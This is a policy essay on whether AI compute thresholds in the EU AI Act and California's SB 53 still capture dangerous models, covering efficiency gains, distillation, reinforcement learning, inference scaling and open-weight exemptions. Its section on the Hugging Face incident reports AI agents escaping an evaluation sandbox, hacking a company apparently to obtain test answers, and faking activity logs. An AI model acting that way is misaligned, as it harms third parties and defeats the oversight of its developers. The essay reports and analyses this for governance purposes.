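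If the compute needed to train a model with this ability falls 3-fold a year, the older rate, it will still be slightly above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after two years. At Epoch AI's best guess of the rate, it will be a tenth of that threshold by then. At 50-fold a year, it will be below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to recognize a general-purpose model. At any of these rates, it falls below the American threshold almost immediately.

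The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the development of more advanced AI. For each level of ability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* identifies the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, then fits a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. Such lines are fragile because few models have known training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of similar methods could suggest a gain of 5^12, more than 200 million-fold, in one year.

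In the online discussion of MIRI's estimate, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the author conceded that some lines start from models such as Grok, which may have used compute inefficiently. Several lines without those models still implied a fall of 16- to 26-fold a year. The estimate measures how quickly developers catch up with existing abilities, which is easier than reaching new ones. That is the relevant measure for a fixed threshold, because the danger is that an exempt model will match an older covered one. I would therefore not dismiss rates above 10-fold, although the evidence for them is thin.

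The compute used in the largest training runs has also been growing, by about 5-fold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose the frontier starts at 10^26 FLOP and everyone has the same methods, which improve 10-fold a year. The most advanced models then improve each year as if their compute had grown 50-fold, while a model held just below the threshold improves as if its compute had grown 10-fold. After two years, the best exempt model would match a frontier model from about 10 months earlier, and after four years, one from about 20 months earlier. Better methods alone would thus leave exempt models behind the frontier, as long as the largest runs keep growing.

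### Learning from an existing model

A developer can also save compute by using a model that is already trained. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Often it learns the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which contain more information than the finished text.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, put the usual limit at about a 10-fold saving, though their examples range from 2.5-fold to 50-fold. At 10-fold, a student trained with 10^25 FLOP could match a teacher trained with 10^26. Many of these students were tiny by current standards, so the figures may not apply to frontier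 models.

Distillation is less useful for surpassing the teacher model than for matching it. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related technique in which a new model learns from one already trained by trial and error. This reduced training compute 10- to 15-fold when the new model only had to match the old one, but only 2- to 5-fold when it had to do better.

In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, builds a larger one around it, and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained, and the method does not require a stronger model. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates of compute savings between 20% and 76%. At those rates, a model that would take 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch would take between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Several of the estimates come from experiments on small, old models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2.

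Developers already use distillation for commercial reasons. Meta, for example, distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth.

### Reinforcement learning after the main run

Pre-training, the main training run, teaches a model to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts problems, often ones with answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This can make the model much more capable with little compute.

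Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's main training run, but o1 also computed for longer before answering, so training does not explain the whole gain. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as its main training run.

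In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that improvements made after the main training run could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, but they did not expect these to let a model skip several generations. The gains since then look larger than they expected. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss captures none of these gains. According to his figures, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a combined measure of ability, while o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o had about the same loss as o3 but scored 127.

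According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on training a smaller model further after its main training run.

Heim and Koessler also recommended that thresholds count only the main training run, because later training usually added little compute and regulators would struggle to track every modified version of a model. The EU and California count later training too, which now looks like the better choice. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training had been growing about 10-fold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. A threshold on the main run alone could then miss most of the compute used to train a model.

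Such a threshold might also push developers toward an exempt method that is more dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss. In response, Kaplan said he expects that a limit on pre-training alone would make companies do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He reports evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic has a stake in how any limit works, but Kaplan is admitting a problem with the company's own methods, which makes his warning more credible.

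### Computing for longer at the time of use

A finished model can do better if it has more inference compute for each task. It can reason at greater length, or try many times and keep the best answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He offers a rule of thumb, in which each tenfold increase counts as one order of magnitude:

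effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute, this gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. That is well above the American threshold, though the model's actual training compute is below even the European one.

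Ord adds that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference compute brings no improvement. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that for most tasks, 100 to 1,000 times as much inference can replace about 100 times as much training, and ability usually levels off after that. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. By their figures, Ord's example works for writing software but not for most other tasks. But the plateaus are moving, and Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

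The other limit is cost, since training is a one-time expense but users pay for inference with every answer. An answer that takes 10,000 times the normal compute costs roughly 10,000 times as much, which is far too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users. The expense matters less to an attacker who needs to find only one flaw in widely used software. Because extra inference also helps most with coding, a training-compute threshold is probably least effective against hacking.

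*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. If that rate continued, an answer that costs $10,000 today would cost $1 in four to six years.

### What the rules count

The EU and California treat these kinds of compute differently. New York and Illinois follow California's approach.

| Compute used for | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
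|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Both stages of an expanded model | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Generating training data with another model | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Inference after release | Does not count | Does not count |

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing thresholds, found that none attaches any obligation to inference. Counting inference compute would be difficult because, as Ord explains, a rule would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Better algorithms add no compute that a rule could count.

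SB 53 is stricter about fine-tuning than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Pistillo and Villalobos note that SB 1047 apparently counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above the threshold. A developer could have started below it and added a great deal of training later.

Adding up more kinds of compute does not fully solve the problem, according to Epoch AI's article. It makes three objections to policies based on compute:

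- An operation spent on reasoning training often adds much more ability than one spent on pre-training, but a simple total gives them equal weight.
- Developers use compute in places that the total leaves out. The rules usually ignore the teacher's training, for instance, and the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.
- A finished model does better with tools such as web search or a programming environment, which need no more training compute.

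Google DeepMind trains very large models, so its staff have an interest in arguing against thresholds. Still, the objections are sound, and the article recommends improving or supplementing compute measures, not necessarily abandoning them. The first objection is the hardest to address because, although a regulator could give more weight to reasoning training, nobody knows what the weight should be, and it probably changes with each new method.

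### Do new abilities still require large training runs?

Defenders of thresholds can answer much of this by pointing out that the first model to reach a new ability has usually needed a great deal of compute. Models trained with less compute catch up later, after regulators have had a chance to study the first one. A distilled model also needs a stronger teacher, which may be above the threshold. Even in its critical article, Epoch AI expects new abilities to keep appearing "at the top of compute spend".

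*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. For the same performance, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer at a scale of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for most of the measured efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023. Both help more at larger scales, so small developers gain less from them than the averages suggest.

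However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolated its results beyond that. The finding is also less reassuring for a threshold as high as 10^26 FLOP. It suggests that a model trained with very little compute will have difficulty matching larger ones, but a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is large enough to get nearly all the benefit.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have likely passed 10^26 FLOP. Pre-training also still matters. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But better algorithms and data can also lower loss, so this does not prove that new abilities require ever larger runs.

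IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. Even so, regulators can no longer count on a threshold of 10^26 to catch a new ability when it first appears. A threshold of 10^25 would probably do better, but Anthropic has not said how far below 10^26 its models were.

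The argument about teachers is weaker, because the duties of a covered teacher's developer do not pass to another company that copies the teacher's abilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, to train other models on Claude's answers. It says that the Chinese company Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models, and that distilled models have come out without comparably strong safeguards. Anthropic is complaining about competitors, but its account fits what is known about how distillation works.

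Developers of strong models can make copying harder. Anthropic says its new defenses have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. It had a commercial reason to build them whether or not Claude exceeded any threshold.

A threshold can still give regulators some warning. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, other developers could reach the same ability with less than 10^26 FLOP after about six months. At 3-fold a year it would take them a year, and distillation could shorten either period. That may be long enough to test the first model and prepare for later ones that need less compute, but only if the first model was above the threshold.

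## Have AI developers moved below the thresholds because of the rules?

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He attributed this largely to better algorithms. His statement is the clearest public sign that leading models are falling below an American threshold. If he is right, some frontier models fell outside SB 53 within a year of its taking effect, but that alone doesn't show that the law was the cause.

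McCandlish gave no total for any model, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular Claude model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP or 2 × 10^25. He also didn't explain what he counted. SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, according to a summary in National Law Review, and it includes training after the main run. If McCandlish counted only pre-training, the law may cover some of the models he described.

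David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, gave a much higher figure on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, but gives no source for the number. Both statements can be true, since McCandlish was describing most Claude models, with Mythos and Fable as possible exceptions, and Sacks was describing the leading models from any company. Each man also had a reason to favor his figure. Sacks was arguing that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 would burden small developers, and that threshold looks more excessive if leading models use 100 times as much compute. Anthropic was calling for federal legislation, and McCandlish's figure suggests how much a threshold of 10^26 would miss.

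SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, so a single large model is enough to bring a company under it. If Mythos or Fable crossed the threshold, Anthropic has to publish a safety framework even if its other models are below it. Those models would be exempt only from the duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a report at release.

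### The Hugging Face incident

A more serious gap in SB 53 became visible in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, apparently to find the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites a court filing that describes about 700 AI agents attacking for two and a half days. They reached five customer data sets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

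SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

None of the published accounts gives training compute as the reason SB 53 did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox. If the models had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, they would not have been frontier models under the law, and the state could have said so. The accounts disagree about what the reason was. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two: the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of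 evaluation OpenAI was running. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, which implies that the law did not apply because the testing was internal.

Arnold and Llerena read the text more closely, and their reading points to the definition of an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. The fourth requires no harm but has three conditions:

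- the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring
- it does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior
- the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

On the second condition, Arnold and Llerena doubt that the exclusion for evaluations applies, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to make the models deceive the company. They think the last condition would be the hardest to meet, since the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

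They were writing in July, before outsiders knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the incident, published a report. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This makes deception easier to show than it was when Snow testified, but the condition about catastrophic risk is still a matter of judgment. The state showed no sign of changing its position in September, when a spokesperson said that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

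Internal testing is not exempt as such. The California Legislature's summary of SB 53 mentions developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, and large developers must send the state summaries of these assessments. The legal ground was therefore most likely the narrow definition of an incident. Newsom's response fits this explanation. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, asked officials to study a broader definition that would cover the recent incidents and did not mention the compute threshold. The state announced the resulting recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

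State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because there were several ways to trigger it. This is plausible but not certain. Both bills set a compute threshold of 10^26, so the difference lies in SB 1047's definition of a safety incident, which included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But the behavior also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and lawyers could have argued about that condition as they did about SB 53's. SB 1047's requirement for a yearly outside audit might have mattered more, because most of what the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit, who agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

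On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which are older and broader than SB 53 and don't depend on training compute or a list of reportable incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during tests, after publicly disclosing only 27. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and any profits from the alleged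 violations. A court could therefore act on conduct that SB 53 did not cover, but only after that conduct had occurred.

There is no sign that OpenAI arranged its test to avoid a reporting duty, so this was a gap in coverage rather than a shift. But a badly drafted fix could cause a shift. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies had to report only what they found in risk assessments, and those assessments had no minimum standard, companies would have a reason to do fewer or weaker ones.

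### Signs that a rule was the cause

Showing that a rule led to smaller training runs would require evidence like that for Japanese cars or Nvidia's chips. Models would cluster just below a threshold. Developers covered by a law would reduce their training runs around the time it passed or took effect, while developers it did not cover would not. Some of those that made the change might say why. Compliance would also have to cost enough, compared with training, to make a smaller run worthwhile.

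The data are too poor to show whether models bunch just below the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Epoch AI, which publishes the best-known estimates of training compute, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. That leaves about 28 between the two thresholds, but the range is too wide to reveal a cluster just below 10^26. Ito and Sallee could find a cluster in Japan because they knew each car's weight. Epoch AI has to infer the compute of many closed models from indirect evidence, and those estimates can easily be off by a factor of two, which is enough to confuse a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP with one at 1.8 × 10^26.

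The European Commission could provide better data. A model just below 10^26 FLOP is well above the EU's own threshold, so a developer that sells it in the EU has to document its training compute and give the Commission that record on request. If the Commission collected these figures and published them without names, economists could test whether developers have moved below the 10^26 threshold because of the rules.

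The known timing suggests that the rules did not lead OpenAI to use less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released that February. No American authority was enforcing a threshold of 10^26 when GPT-5 came out. Trump had revoked the executive order, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and not yet signed SB 53. OpenAI might have expected SB 53, but Epoch AI attributes the decrease to a greater focus on later training, which could have happened without any law. The EU's duties began in August 2025, but GPT-5 was almost certainly above 10^25, so using somewhat less compute would not have avoided them.

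The Claude models McCandlish described came out after SB 53 took effect, but he gave no training compute totals for them or for earlier models. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the timing whether Anthropic changed its approach.

Comparing jurisdictions is also difficult, because developers usually train one model for the whole world. SB 53 gives Chinese companies that don't sell in California no reason to limit their compute. Some of their models, such as DeepSeek-V3, still used far less than the law's threshold, but the companies' shortage of chips is enough to explain this.

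The EU offers a slightly better comparison because its threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is ten times lower. If developers were trying to stay below it, few models should have crossed it as the duties approached, but Epoch AI counted six new ones above it in about two months in early 2025. Some developers may have responded to the rule by hurrying to release models before the duties began, rather than by making them smaller.

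No developer appears to have said publicly that it kept a model below a threshold to avoid a law. Companies rarely disclose such decisions, although Subaru officials were open about the extra clearance that qualified the Outback as a truck. Anthropic's behavior supports McCandlish's explanation. It announced how many of its models fall outside SB 53 while calling for federal legislation, which a company that had shrunk its models to avoid the law would be unlikely to do. OpenAI, which fought SB 1047, has also asked for a stronger SB 53. Large companies may have a less flattering motive, in line with Sacks's objection, because they can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than smaller competitors, but a company with that motive would not try to avoid the threshold either.

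The low cost of compliance is the best evidence against a shift below the 10^26 threshold. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the main duties as a safety framework, release reports, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports, and channels for whistleblowers. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Suppose all this takes ten employees at $500,000 each, or $5 million a year. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a 10^26 training run would cost about $70 million, so a year of compliance would cost about 7% of that.

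Much of that cost also stays the same however many covered models a company trains, so a developer could avoid it only by keeping every training run below the threshold, including the one for its best model. A company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that has the full duties, would save about 1% of its revenue. Few companies would risk falling behind their competitors to save that much.

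Compliance costs are larger relative to training costs at the EU's threshold. A 10^25 run cost about $7 million by the 2024 estimate, so $5 million in compliance costs would add about 70%, and the EU's duties are heavier than California's. A small developer might well prefer to stop training at 9 × 10^24. If a compute threshold is causing a shift anywhere, it is most likely among small companies near 10^25, which get much less attention than Anthropic.

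### Would developers have used less compute anyway?

If developers cut compute simply to save money, the Claude models could have drifted below the thresholds without any law. Dean Ball made this argument in the Hyperdimensional essay on compute thresholds, when he was an independent critic of such rules. He now works at OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

Ball's examples predate any law that imposed serious duties at the 10^26 threshold. Cohere had released a model that outperformed the original GPT-4 from a year earlier, and he estimated that it had about one-eighteenth as many parameters. The Japanese company Sakana AI had merged existing models into one that outperformed all of them, without training anything from scratch. Ball also repeated a rumor that OpenAI had shrunk the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 it served to customers by 80–90%. The rumor and the comparison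 with GPT-4 both depend on sizes that OpenAI never published, but nobody disputes the general trend toward more efficient models.

Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year, but they don't explain why a company's best models would stay below 10^26 operations. A developer that doubles its efficiency can halve its compute or use the same amount to train a better model. For years the leading companies chose to train better models, and their largest training runs kept growing.

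Drift can still explain the Claude models if Anthropic had better uses for its chips than larger training runs. Even without SB 53, developers would also need computing power to serve customers, run experiments, generate training data and automate their own research. Kumar and Manning assumed that only 40% of AI compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, falling to 30% in 2027.

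Thresholds probably give developers an added incentive to use less compute, as Ball acknowledged. But if complying costs a few percent of what a training run costs, the added incentive at 10^26 operations must be small compared with the money a developer saves by training more efficiently. Nearly all of the pattern McCandlish described is therefore probably due to efficiency improvements that developers would have made without the rules.

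### How many models were supposed to be covered?

Most forecasters expected the thresholds to cover more and more models. Ball thought that a threshold fixed at 10^26 would eventually put much of the AI industry under government oversight, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. In October 2025, the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* likewise warned that more models could cross the threshold over time. Even as a fixed threshold covers more models, it can miss others that are just as powerful but trained with less compute, which was the concern raised in Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

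Kumar and Manning made the most detailed forecast in April 2025. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a compromise between estimates of 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when the models in each tenfold size range got about ten times as much compute in total as those in the range below. After running the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, they reported the median and the range that contained 90% of the results:

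| Training compute | Epoch AI's count, April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast for end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 30 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | not given | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a comparable count for late 2026, so the forecast can only be compared with scattered evidence. At the 10^25 threshold, the forecast looked slightly low at first, because six new models appeared in two months and the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025 if that pace had continued. At 10^27, Sacks's figure for leading models is consistent with the forecast of about two models.

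The Claude disclosure makes the forecast for 10^26 look high. The forecast has the count rising from 2 models to 24 in 20 months. If six companies could afford runs of that size, each would have needed to release three or four such models. Anthropic, one of the companies most likely to have released them, says most of its 2026 models were smaller. Its rivals may have released enough to make up for this, but the true number could easily be closer to 12 than 24.

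Even if there were clearly fewer models above the thresholds than forecast, that would not show that rules were the cause. Kumar and Manning warned that thresholds could make covered models less attractive to release, which would make their forecast too high. It would also be too high if developers spent a smaller share of their compute on large training runs than in the past. The numbers of models from 2020 to 2023 all fell within the forecast's 90% ranges, but this was an easy test because Kumar and Manning had fitted their forecasting model to data from those years. They also counted only released models, so a developer that kept its largest model for internal use would reduce the count without training anything smaller.

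## Do exemptions for open-weight and internally used models cover dangerous systems?

A developer can also escape some rules by changing only how it releases a model. It can publish the trained parameters, making the model open-weight, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Or it can limit the model to internal use by its own staff. Exemptions for either choice depend on who can access the model rather than what it can do, so they can cover very capable systems.

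### The federal exemption for open models

In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), to design a voluntary program through which developers could give the government up to 30 days of early access to the strongest models. Officials described the finished framework to companies on August 4. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and states that it does not restrict open models after their release. Ramkumar's sources expected it to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not to Meta or SpaceX.

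*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, so these details come from people who attended briefings. The exemption may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that an open model might face review if its abilities improved sharply.

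The program is less voluntary than it sounds, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which temporarily ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request and had to wait until July for approval of a broad launch. The center often criticizes Trump, but OpenAI's announcement confirms the request. Exemption from the program is therefore more valuable to developers than it would be if the program were fully voluntary.

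The government could take Mythos and Fable off the market because Anthropic controlled access to them, but it could not have done the same with an open model that people had already downloaded.

### The European exemption

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains.

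Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a model like it would face the full duties whatever its license. DeepSeek-V3 took less compute to train and could qualify for the exemption. The European rule can therefore miss a dangerous open model trained below the threshold, unless the Commission designates it individually. The rule still covers the largest open models, whereas the American framework exempts open models regardless of capability.

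### Arguments for and against exempting open models

Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter in July 2026 defending open models. They warned that "premature restrictions" would weaken competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). None of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, and they did not sign, so both groups were on the side that suited their business.

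Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no models to sell, also sees benefits in open models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can run these models privately, adapt them, and rely on them not to change. Outside researchers can also study the parameters directly, which some safety research requires.

The case against exempting open-weight models is that a developer that publishes a model's parameters permanently gives up most ways of preventing misuse. It can no longer monitor users, ban them, improve its filters or withdraw the model. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone with the parameters can often reverse that training easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers did not need to reverse its training because asking again a few times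 was enough.

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to restore. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model still did well in later hacking tests.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It gave the models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, but on the networks it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The US government's testing center, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 and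 behind newer American models.

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its parameters. One test used 41 real flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code. The strongest models were able to run code of their choice, the most serious outcome, in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. But in one of ten attempts Kimi K3 finished the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

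Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has since matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that led the field in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two about equal on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, though neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November, so the open model was only about five months behind, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training data.

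Open models lag behind closed ones by a similar amount on measures of general ability. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models for the public tests, so the longer lag could be closer to the truth. None of these results show how well open models could help someone make a biological weapon, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

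A model several months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open model GLM 5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases. Someone who downloads such a model could attack users before they receive the update, without any developer monitoring how the model is used.

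Trump's order followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, now matches Mythos 5, a later Mythos model, so it has probably reached the level that first alarmed officials, at least in hacking.

Kimi K3.1 Pro would escape review even without the American exemption, because the framework depends on cooperation from American developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one policy adviser said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. Most American open models are probably too weak to count as state-of-the-art, so they would also be outside the framework without the exemption. The exemption will matter more if an American company releases an open model as capable as the best closed ones.

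### Has the exemption led companies to publish models?

There is no public sign that any company has published a model to avoid federal review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that interest in open models was already surging when officials presented the framework. Low cost is enough to explain much of that interest. Moonshot announced the open release of Kimi K3 in July, before the framework was final, and it would not have faced the review anyway.

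A leading company would also lose more by publishing a model than by accepting review. If its lead is four to seven months, a 30-day delay uses up between a seventh and a quarter of it. Publishing the model ends the lead at once, because competitors can run it and sell access to it. A company like Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising and has published models before, has a stronger incentive to avoid review by publishing. But even Meta could not count on the exemption, because officials are considering ending it.

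Customers could move to exempt models even if developers do not. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. If review delays a closed American model, some customers may choose an open Chinese one instead. The companies that signed the July letter predicted the opposite, that restricting open models would help Chinese developers. Both effects are possible, and neither side has offered figures.

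In Europe, the exemption gives an open-source developer planning a training run near 10^25 FLOP one more reason to stay below that threshold. The developer would avoid some documentation as well as the much heavier systemic-risk duties. The documentation alone is unlikely to determine the size of a training run, and there is no evidence that it has.

### Which duties apply without a release?

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only inside the company that developed it. Apollo, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI, considers automated AI research one of the most worrying internal uses. The main rules treat internal use very differently:

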